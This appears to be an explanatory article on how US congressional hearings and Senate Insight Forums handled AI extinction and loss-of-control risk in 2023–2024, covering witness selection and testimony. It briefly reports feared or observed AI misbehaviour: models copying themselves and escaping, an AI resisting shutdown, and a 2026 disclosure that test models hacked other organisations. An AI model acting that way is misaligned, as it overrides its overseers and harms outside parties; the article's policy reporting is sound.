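# Congressional testimony on AI risk and the place of existential-risk organisations in government hearings

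## How does a witness come to speak before Congress?

Since 2023, committees of the United States Congress have repeatedly asked witnesses whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or kill everyone. These witnesses include company executives, university scientists and staff of a small group of organisations that exist to reduce that danger. Researchers call it existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Much of the worry is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

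The two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, do most of their detailed work in committees, each with its own field, such as science or the judiciary. People can testify to a committee only if it asks them to, so its choice of witnesses strongly influences which views of AI enter the record.

### From the chair's decision to the printed record

A hearing is a formal committee session, normally public, whose testimony enters the official record. The committee's chair, a member of the chamber's majority party, starts the process by choosing the subject and date. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, says in its guide *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) that a House chair must ordinarily announce both at least a week ahead.

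Committee staff identify possible witnesses, often interview them, and consider which viewpoints the panel should include, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The chair usually sends the formal invitation letter. Committees generally seek a range of views, but they may invite witnesses from only one side.

Staff of the two parties normally agree on the witness list. If they cannot, rules in both chambers let a majority of the committee's minority members demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) that senators rarely invoke this rule because the majority nearly always invites the minority's witnesses anyway. Even when they invoke it, the chair sets the day and can add other witnesses. In *How Are Politicians Informed*, the political scientists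 Ban, Park and You therefore treat the chair as the gatekeeper.

The search for witnesses also depends on what a committee's own staff know. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House led the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal expertise then sharply cut the number of technical and scientific witnesses they invited.

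Once invited, a witness prepares a written statement, usually much longer than the spoken one. Senate committees typically want it 24 to 72 hours before the hearing and seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide to testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). In the House, a witness from outside government must attach a CV and disclose three years of federal grants and foreign-government payments related to the hearing's subject. The witness must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The House does not require witnesses to disclose private donations, so a charity that depends on one philanthropist can send a witness without naming the philanthropist, unless the committee asks.

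The chair opens the hearing, usually followed by the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority. Each witness then summarises their written statement in about five minutes. Members question the panel in turn, commonly alternating between the parties, and House members get five minutes each. Staff often draft the questions. Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings about legislation. Attendance can be thin, because two members are enough to take testimony in the House and one is enough on most Senate committees. After the hearing, members can send witnesses further questions to answer in writing.

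Anyone who watches only the video of a hearing can miss most of what a witness told the committee, because much of it may be in writing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the printed record of an early AI hearing, held by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June 2023. The five witnesses were the heads of two policy institutes, a venture capitalist, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and a Harvard fellow. Going by the table of contents, the spoken statement of Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, takes up about two pages, his written statement about five, and his answers to questions sent after the hearing about eleven.

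### Other kinds of session

Legislators also hear from experts in settings that leave much less behind.

| Session | Who takes part | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Committee members and witnesses, with press and public watching | Written statements, a transcript or recording, often later written answers |
| Closed hearing | The same, after the committee votes to exclude the public, for instance on national-security grounds | Normally a transcript, which the committee can keep secret |
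| Closed forum | Legislators and invited guests, outside the rules for hearings | Whatever the organisers or guests choose to publish |
| Roundtable | Members and several experts in a looser discussion | Varies: a committee may publish a recording or only a notice |
| Private briefing | One or more legislators, or only their staff, with an expert | No official record |
| Transcribed interview | Committee investigators and a witness who has agreed to talk | A transcript, which the committee may or may not release |
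| Deposition | Committee investigators and a witness under oath, by compulsion if necessary | A sworn transcript, also private at first |

The best-known closed forums on AI are the Insight Forums, nine Senate meetings held between September and December 2023.

Committees use interviews and depositions in investigations. The law firm Covington notes in *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) that many witnesses who give non-public testimony do so in voluntary interviews, although the rules for compelled depositions shape the negotiation over terms. Lying to the committee is illegal even when a witness is not under oath, because the federal law against false statements covers any investigation or review that a committee conducts under its authority.

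Private contact is probably the most common of these forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal tools, such as staff contacts and voluntary briefings, as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. An organisation that gives a hundred briefings but never appears at a hearing leaves almost nothing in the official record, so a count of testimony would omit those briefings.

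### Invitations and subpoenas

A witness can decline an invitation to testify, but few do, since most people regard testimony as a chance to publicise their views. Advocacy groups have good reason to accept, while the head of a company under criticism may be less willing. Committees can compel a reluctant witness with a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents.

Wilful refusal to obey a subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. Congress cannot prosecute, so the House or Senate refers the case to the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to pursue it. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. Both routes are slow, and committees generally try to get what they want by agreement.

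The power to subpoena a witness rests mainly with the majority party, which supplies the committee chairs and ordinarily holds most of the committee seats. In the House, the Congressional Research Service reports, the vast majority of committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can act without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate committees have their own procedures, which may include a committee vote. A ranking member can therefore sometimes obstruct a subpoena in the Senate, but the minority cannot issue one by itself in either chamber. The minority has a right to call witnesses, but they may decline like any other witness, and the committee need not compel them.

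House Democrats ran into this limit in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations. Representative Greg Casar of Texas led 18 members in a letter asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies and with independent experts, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the signatories could neither convene such a hearing nor compel anyone to attend. Democrats also wrote directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies replied, but Casar's office (2026) complained in September that the answers fell short and that OpenAI had not released the logs the members wanted. A committee with a willing chair could have subpoenaed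 those logs. If an election changes the majority in a chamber, the subpoena power passes to the other party when the new Congress convenes, next in January 2027.

### What a committee wants from a hearing

The official purpose of every hearing is to gather information. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings explore a subject on which Congress may pass a law, and oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing by officials or private companies. In confirmation hearings, senators question the president's nominees. The types overlap. A committee can hold a legislative hearing before any bill exists, and it does not have to write one afterwards.

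Committees also hold hearings for publicity. They sometimes invite a celebrity to attract the press, and a chair can pick witnesses who will publicly express views the chair already holds. Ban, Park and You argue in *Hearings on the Hill* that members usually use hearings both to get the expert information they need to make workable policy and to promote their party's agenda in public.

Testimony can also help build the case for a particular bill. At the end of a hearing on AI in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, thanked the witnesses for strengthening the legislative framework he was drafting. He said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had testified earlier that year. Blumenthal was collecting support that he could cite to colleagues,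 though he may well have learned something from these witnesses too.

A hearing's purpose affects whom the committee invites. Ban and colleagues found that from 1960 to 2018, committees turned more to think tanks, universities and government officials when no bill was on the table. When there was a specific bill, they turned more to trade associations, labour unions and other membership groups, whose support or opposition helps show whether the bill can pass. The data end before Congress took up extinction from AI. If the pattern has held, a small research organisation has its best chance of being invited to an exploratory hearing, before anyone has drafted a bill.

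### Risk organisations and their neighbours

Here, a risk organisation means a body whose main stated purpose is to study or reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Six are most relevant to what follows.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000 and argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.
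- The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, campaigns on dangerous technologies and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research and published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
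- The AI Futures Project, under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts how AI may develop and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.
- The AI Policy Network is an advocacy group that lobbies Congress to prepare for much more capable AI.
- ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, briefs legislators one by one and asks them to support limits on superintelligence.

Evaluators, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, are a borderline case. METR, in Berkeley, measures, among other things, how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers or covertly pursuing its own aims. Both were founded out of concern about catastrophe, but they mainly produce measurements and often work with the companies whose models they test. Including evaluators makes the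 presence of risk organisations in Congress look larger, so anyone counting has to state whether they are included.

General policy institutes are easier to set apart because preventing an AI catastrophe is not their main purpose. RAND began in the 1940s as a research project for the US Air Force and now studies subjects from defence to health care. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, works on technology and national security. Both have published on severe AI risks, and their heads were the two policy-institute witnesses at the Science Committee's hearing in June 2023.

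### Counting by employer and counting by argument

The simplest way to measure how often Congress hears that AI could end humanity is to count the witnesses who work for risk organisations. The count is easy to check because committees publish witnesses' affiliations, but it leaves out many people who made the argument. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warned a Senate subcommittee about loss of control in July 2023, were university professors, so they would count as academics. An AI executive who gave the same warning would count as an industry witness.

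The method also errs in the other direction, because someone on a risk organisation's staff might spend the whole five minutes on export controls for computer chips and never mention extinction. Some people also have two affiliations. Tegmark is both a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, so his category depends on which post the committee prints beside his name.

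Political scientists have faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ban and colleagues sorted witnesses into 18 types by affiliation, because both committees and researchers can see it. They chose not to treat affiliation as a proxy for ideology, partly because earlier research had found widely differing views among groups of the same type. None of the 18 types is specific to risk organisations. Think tanks and universities share one type and non-profits are in another, and MIRI could plausibly go into either.

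The alternative is to count as a risk witness anyone, whatever their employer, who tells legislators that AI could kill or disempower humanity. This fits the question better, but someone has to read and judge the testimony. At the June 2023 hearing the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said that "some have even posited existential risks" from AI. A witness who said the same would be reporting a fear without endorsing it, and two careful readers might classify that witness differently. The total also depends on how much of the record they read, since some witnesses raise extinction only when a member asks or in written answers they send weeks later.

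## How did extinction risk enter open hearings in 2023 and 2024?

Congress held hearings on AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", with witnesses from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a Texas cancer centre and OpenAI. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, was the closest thing to a risk organisation on the panel, because its founders had set it up partly out of worry about where AI might lead.

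Long-term danger was an awkward subject in those years. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that when OpenAI started, even the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) was far outside accepted opinion. ChatGPT quickly changed that, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at the same hearing that Congress could not have held it a year earlier because the public had not yet noticed the technology.

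### 16 May 2023: from human survival to jobs

That hearing was the first in a series by the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, ran it with Hawley, the ranking member. The witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI systems' reliability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee. The witnesses testified under oath, as is the committee's custom.

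Blumenthal compared AI to social media, which he said Congress had failed to regulate in time, and urged it not to make the same mistake again. He began by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written, then listed harms that people had already suffered, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, but most of his questions were about the manipulation of voters and consumers.

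Blumenthal raised human survival early by reading out a sentence Altman had published in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman accepted the change of subject and talked about employment. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool and not a creature, and said he was optimistic about the jobs of the future.

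After giving his own answer about jobs, Marcus told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". No senator pressed him further. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, though two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

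John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the bluntest remark of the day. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. The question was partly a joke, and it was more about dangerous people than machines escaping human control. Montgomery called for transparency and Marcus for a safety review before release. Only Altman took up the premise, proposing safety standards that included a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

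That answer, a few sentences long, is the closest thing to a discussion of loss of control in the May transcript. Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money.

Other exchanges touched on the subject indirectly. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a broad technology. Altman replied that he wanted licences less for existing models than for those that would come as the field moved towards AGI. When Cory Booker of New Jersey said the genie was out of the bottle, Marcus answered that more genies were on the way, including machines that could improve themselves. Blumenthal asked when, and Marcus said it might take two years or twenty.

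Near the end of the hearing, Marcus complained that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", but added that he did not think the technology had reached that point. Altman said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to leave room for the problems of more capable systems. Blumenthal said that he agreed, having already talked to Altman privately, and that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus then said Altman's fears were sincere and physically apparent to someone sitting beside him.

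The most direct statements that day about everyone dying came from two senators, one of whom was quoting a witness. No witness used the word "extinction". Shortly before the hearing ended, Hawley read out a list he had kept of the harms of generative AI: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, then went straight on to the question of a pause.

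### A letter without its authors

Hawley was referring to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The institute had no witness on the panel, so Marcus, who had signed the letter, explained it. He corrected Hawley's description, pointing out that the letter called for a halt only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to AI research in general. But he said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he really wanted to hold back the release of new systems to huge numbers of people until someone had checked their safety.

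Nobody else in the room defended a pause either. Altman said the letter had the wrong frame because what mattered was whether a model passed its safety tests, not how many months had gone by. He added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait, and compared stopping outright to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker said "There will be no pause", and Marcus agreed.

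Blumenthal did enter a memorandum from the institute into the printed record. It is dated the day before the hearing and takes up about three pages, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, fills more than 1,200 pages of the same appendix. The memorandum was a poor substitute for testifying, because a witness could have answered Altman's objection on the spot, or at least said what should happen after the six months were up. Altman had asked that question, and nobody answered it.

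### 25 July 2023: the chair raises extinction himself

The second panel consisted of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two professors of computer science, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which had come out between the two hearings. Unlike the first panel, it had no witness who argued, as Marcus had, that the field was a long way from AGI, and none from a company like IBM, which preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

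Blumenthal's opening statement had changed too. According to the hearing's printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he kept hearing the word "scary" from people in Connecticut and elsewhere. He said the science-fiction image of an out-of-control machine copying itself held their attention. He then told the witnesses that their written statements had reinforced those nightmares by setting out the dangers objectively, including "potentially even human extinction". He also described an AI that resists being switched off and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

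Blumenthal chose the witnesses and the subject, but by his own account he was also responding to what he had read in their statements. He mentioned a private conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its models for biological dangers. His opening remarks may therefore already have reflected the witnesses' concerns. The Center for AI Safety's statement may have influenced his framing too, since he observed that many more experts than these three had spoken of an existential threat.

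He said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and again called job loss one of the worst nightmares.

Hawley instead used his opening to name workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. He described dystopia as a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments. That fear is about who controls AI, and it assumes that AI is under someone's control.

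The witnesses treated loss of control in noticeably different ways in their spoken statements:

- Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term, and put the possibility that autonomous models might "threaten humanity" in the last group. He then spent his five minutes on the medium-term group, above all the prospect that within two or three years AI could help many more people to make biological weapons.
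- Bengio placed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" at the far end of a range that began with discrimination. He said that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI might be years or decades away, where they had once assumed decades or centuries.
- Russell made it his main subject. Most of his work over the past decade, he said, had been on one problem: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?"

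None of the three witnesses said "extinction" in these opening remarks, although the chair did. Counting uses of the word would therefore miss three people who plainly qualify as risk witnesses.

Senators barely mentioned extinction risk in the first round of questions. Blumenthal began with threats to the 2024 election, and Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake political videos, telephone scams and access to data for researchers. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose work trains AI systems. She also described how many times a country singer had to refresh a playlist before a woman's song appeared.

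Blumenthal returned to "superhuman AI" in the second round. He understood all three witnesses to agree that it was perhaps only a couple of years away. He imagined a system that could, on its own initiative, create a pandemic virus, decide who should not be president or contaminate Washington's water supply, and he asked whether humans were capable of countermeasures.

Amodei thought truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. He said the most urgent need was a way to measure whether a danger existed, and warned that without one, any regulator would be a rubber stamp. Bengio corrected the timescale, saying it could be a few years or a couple of decades. He also told the senators that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, but did not explain at the hearing how he reached that figure. Russell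 agreed that researchers had not yet solved the problem and said he preferred methods that offered mathematical guarantees.

Blumenthal later asked about "safety brakes", meaning a legal duty to be able to shut a system down. He conceded that an AI spreading like a virus sounded "a bit like science fiction". Amodei supported safety brakes, saying that some systems would pass tests and later prove unsafe. Asked about AutoGPT, a program that set a chatbot to work on tasks across the internet, Amodei said it was not very effective and did not yet pose much danger, but showed where the field was heading.

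The idea of a pause made no more progress than it had in May. Blumenthal raised it only to say that he did not think it would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush. But he now said firmly that AI needed a regulatory agency, which would also fund research on countermeasures against out-of-control systems. In May he had mostly warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientists.

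The hearing pleased people who worked on existential risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended both witnesses and senators for their substantive discussion of the subject. The center, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, did not take part in the hearing.

Its praise was fair, but only five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May, on a day when many were still flying back to Washington. Blumenthal was the only one of the five who asked about loss of control. Hawley's second round covered chip supplies from Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan workers, who had earned less than four dollars an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. If another senator had chaired the hearing, the same three witnesses might have spent the afternoon on elections and copyright.

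### Hearings about innovation and national security

Other committees gave the subject less attention. The House Science Committee, under Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, held its hearing, "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), on 22 June 2023, between the two Senate sessions. Zoe Lofgren mentioned existential risk in passing, but the committee had invited a panel suited to debating how the United States could stay ahead in AI and use it well.

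RAND and CSET, whose heads sat on that panel, both supplied witnesses again on 19 September 2023, to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee concerned with threats from advanced technology. National-security hearings give witnesses an opportunity to discuss catastrophe, since members of such committees are used to thinking about weapons and hostile states. They are better suited to discussing misuse, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, than a system that escapes its makers' control. In July Amodei had likewise led with biological weapons, which he presented as a grave threat to national security, and left autonomous AI mostly to his written statement.

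Blumenthal's own series of hearings moved on to drafting legislation. The session of 12 September 2023 appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* under the subtitle "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Its witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The panel suited drafting because it included representatives of two companies that any new rules would affect and a lawyer who could criticise the rules.

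### September 2024: the insiders

A year later, on 17 September 2024, Blumenthal tried another kind of witness when the subcommittee held a session on "Insiders' Perspectives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google; David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who represented the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and also taught at Berkeley; and Helen Toner of CSET.

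The hearing's title presented it as an account of what people inside the companies believed and did, as opposed to what their chief executives were willing to say in public. Toner's place on the panel makes sense only as that of an insider. She was on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, and left after he returned to the company a few days later. The witness lists in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) and on the committee's own page give only her post at Georgetown, so a count by listed affiliation would put the best-known insider of the four under policy institutes.

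Toner told the senators that many people inside the leading AI companies took the goal of AGI entirely seriously. She said some of them thought it could be only a few years away, and many believed it would be hugely disruptive at least and could at worst lead to human extinction. Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, said nobody yet knew how to ensure that AGI systems would be safe and under control.

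Like Lofgren, Toner was reporting what other people believed, but she had sat on the board of one of these companies, and her evidence concerned the people who build the technology. Her testimony is relevant to policy even for a senator who thinks those people are wrong, since governments rarely leave a company unregulated when its staff believe their product might kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because although employees of an AI company may know more than outsiders about what is coming, they have also chosen to work among colleagues who take AGI seriously.

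Former insiders also filled a gap that the May 2023 hearing had exposed. When Altman answered vaguely about his worst fear, the senators could turn only to Marcus, a rival expert who was guessing. Saunders and Toner could speak about OpenAI from experience and no longer had positions there to protect.

### Testing the claim against the witness lists

On one reading, company heads and professors put extinction risk before Congress in these two years, while risk organisations were almost absent from open hearings. The table sorts the witnesses at five of the hearings by the affiliation they appeared under.

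| Hearing | Companies and investors | Universities | Policy institutes and other non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, 16 May 2023 | Altman (OpenAI), Montgomery (IBM) | Marcus (New York University) | None |
| House Science, 22 June 2023 | Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital) | Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard) | Jason Matheny (RAND), Dewey Murdick (CSET) |
| Senate Judiciary, 25 July 2023 | Amodei (Anthropic) | Bengio (Montreal), Russell (Berkeley) | None |
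| Senate Judiciary, 12 September 2023 | Smith (Microsoft), Dally (NVIDIA) | Hartzog (Boston University) | None |
| Senate Judiciary, 17 September 2024 | Mitchell (formerly Google), Saunders (formerly OpenAI) | None | Toner (CSET), Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) |

None of the eighteen witnesses represented MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or any other risk organisation, and none came from an evaluator such as METR. That half of the reading is correct for these panels, but other committees held AI hearings in the same period, and the five witness lists don't show who testified at those.

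Russell is hard to classify. He appears on the printed list as a professor, but Blumenthal also introduced him as director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that works on keeping AI systems under human control. Given that purpose, the centre could well count as a risk organisation. Anthropic raises a similar difficulty, since Blumenthal introduced it as "an AI safety and research company", although it sells a chatbot and competes with OpenAI. Under a broad enough definition, two of July's three witnesses came from organisations devoted to AI safety. Including Anthropic would be hard to defend, but Russell's centre is a closer call.

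The other half of the reading is less accurate. It fits July 2023, when one chief executive and two professors made the case. In May, the company head avoided the subject and two senators brought it up. In 2024, a former employee and a former board member raised it. The claim about company heads therefore rests largely on Amodei, who raised the long-term danger and then chose to talk about something else.

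It is harder to establish why risk organisations were missing. In May, Blumenthal said he hoped to hear next from industry leaders, experts, academics and the public. He may not have been deliberately excluding advocacy groups, but he was not looking for them either. He also wanted to write a law that could pass, and Altman's request for a licensing agency was far more useful for that than the pause the best-known risk organisation was then demanding. A chair who can get the head of OpenAI, or one of the most celebrated researchers in the field, also has little reason to invite somebody most senators have never heard of. Bengio and Russell could give much the same warning, and no young non-profit could match their reputations.

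Depending on executives for any part of that warning was risky because they could change their minds about what Congress ought to do. In May 2023, Altman told senators that he would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency to license powerful models. On 8 May 2025, he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chip maker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that all four were by then urging lawmakers to leave the industry alone.

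## What happened at the Senate's closed forum on AI doomsday scenarios?

While Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee was holding its hearings in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, organised nine Insight Forums on AI. At the eighth, he asked seventeen specialists, one of whom ran a risk organisation, how likely they thought AI was to end in disaster. The senators kept out the press and public and published no transcript.

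### Why Schumer wanted something other than hearings

In June 2023, at a Washington think tank, Schumer explained the idea in a speech that his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He said that each member at a hearing asks questions for five minutes on a different issue, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Congress also had little earlier AI legislation to build on. He wanted executives, scientists, advocates, workers and some sceptics to argue with one another around a table, doing "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the laws.

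The July hearing supports his view to some extent, since questions about superhuman AI shared the time with many on other subjects. His plan gave the subject its own session. He had already listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as one of ten topics in June.

Three senators ran the forums with Schumer: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Any other senator could attend, but VentureBeat reported that Schumer wanted senators and their staff to "just listen" while the experts talked.

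### Complaints about the doors and the guests

The first forum, on 13 September 2023, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, the heads of Google and Microsoft, and union and civil-rights leaders. Axios obtained a schedule showing that only the four hosts could question the guests. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, used theirs to raise existential risk, according to an anonymous attendee quoted in Fortune (2023). In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, a transcript of his comments outside the room, Schumer said that more than 60 senators had come and that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI.

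Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the secrecy. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, she said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress to protect their near-monopolies could do it in public. Josh Hawley, who had questioned Altman under oath in May, refused to attend. According to another Fortune (2023) report, he told reporters that he rejected the idea of learning from "the biggest monopolists in the world".

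The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more human-rights organisations that represented Black, brown, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI complained that companies were doing most of the talking.

Schumer defended the guest list on the Senate floor the day before the forum. "We have a balanced and diverse group at the table", he said, pointing to AI researchers and ethicists and to people from labour, civil rights, academia and defence. That description fits the series as a whole better than it fits the first forum. According to Miller (2023), whose *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* is the fullest account of the series, about three-fifths of the first forum's guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that later guest lists were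 more varied, but that the unbalanced first one had probably been the most visible.

Some guests liked that the forums were closed. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that without cameras nobody was trying for a partisan television moment (*2023’s most pleasant surprise*, 2023). He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Their presence may have mattered more than the number of senators, because staff do much of the work of preparing legislation.

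### Tegmark at the second forum

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took part in the second forum on 24 October. This was a more direct role than his institute had in the May hearing, to which it sent a memorandum, although the forum's subject was innovation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, also took part. A week earlier he had published a manifesto that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder.

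Some observers had expected the two of them to drown out everyone else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that the "expected issues", including existential risk, "came up but didn't dominate". About 20 senators attended at least part of the meeting.

### 6 December 2023: seventeen answers in thirty seconds each

The eighth forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both testified in July; Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. The other twelve included the technology investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, a trade-union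 official, and researchers who study AI's effects on society.

Only six senators attended any part of the forum: the four hosts and two Democrats, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley is on Miller's list. But the room was more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff.

Schumer set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he told participants that the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, if any, the country needed. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the most capable humans, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed AGI development.

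He then asked all seventeen for their p(doom) and p(hope) for AGI, in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and p(hope) presumably meant the chance that things go well. In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), one participant called the exercise "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed the topic had come up but would not reveal his own number.

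Bourgon estimated the risk to be somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller that he saw little use in pinning it down, because a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette were all "unacceptably high" risks. Those odds range from about 17 to 50 per cent, which is wide for a forecast, but in his view the policy would be the same at either end. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

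Russell rejected the question. The threat "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", he told Miller, because people are deciding what will happen and not merely predicting it, as they would the weather. Someone who expects Congress to act might give a lower number than someone who expects it to do nothing, even if they agree entirely about the technology. Bengio had told senators in July that the right regulation could make a rogue AI far less likely. Anyone who agreed with him would have needed at least two numbers, one for each course Congress might take.

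Several participants had said zero, and Russell told Miller that they "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in the matter, such as people who worked for or invested in AI companies. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

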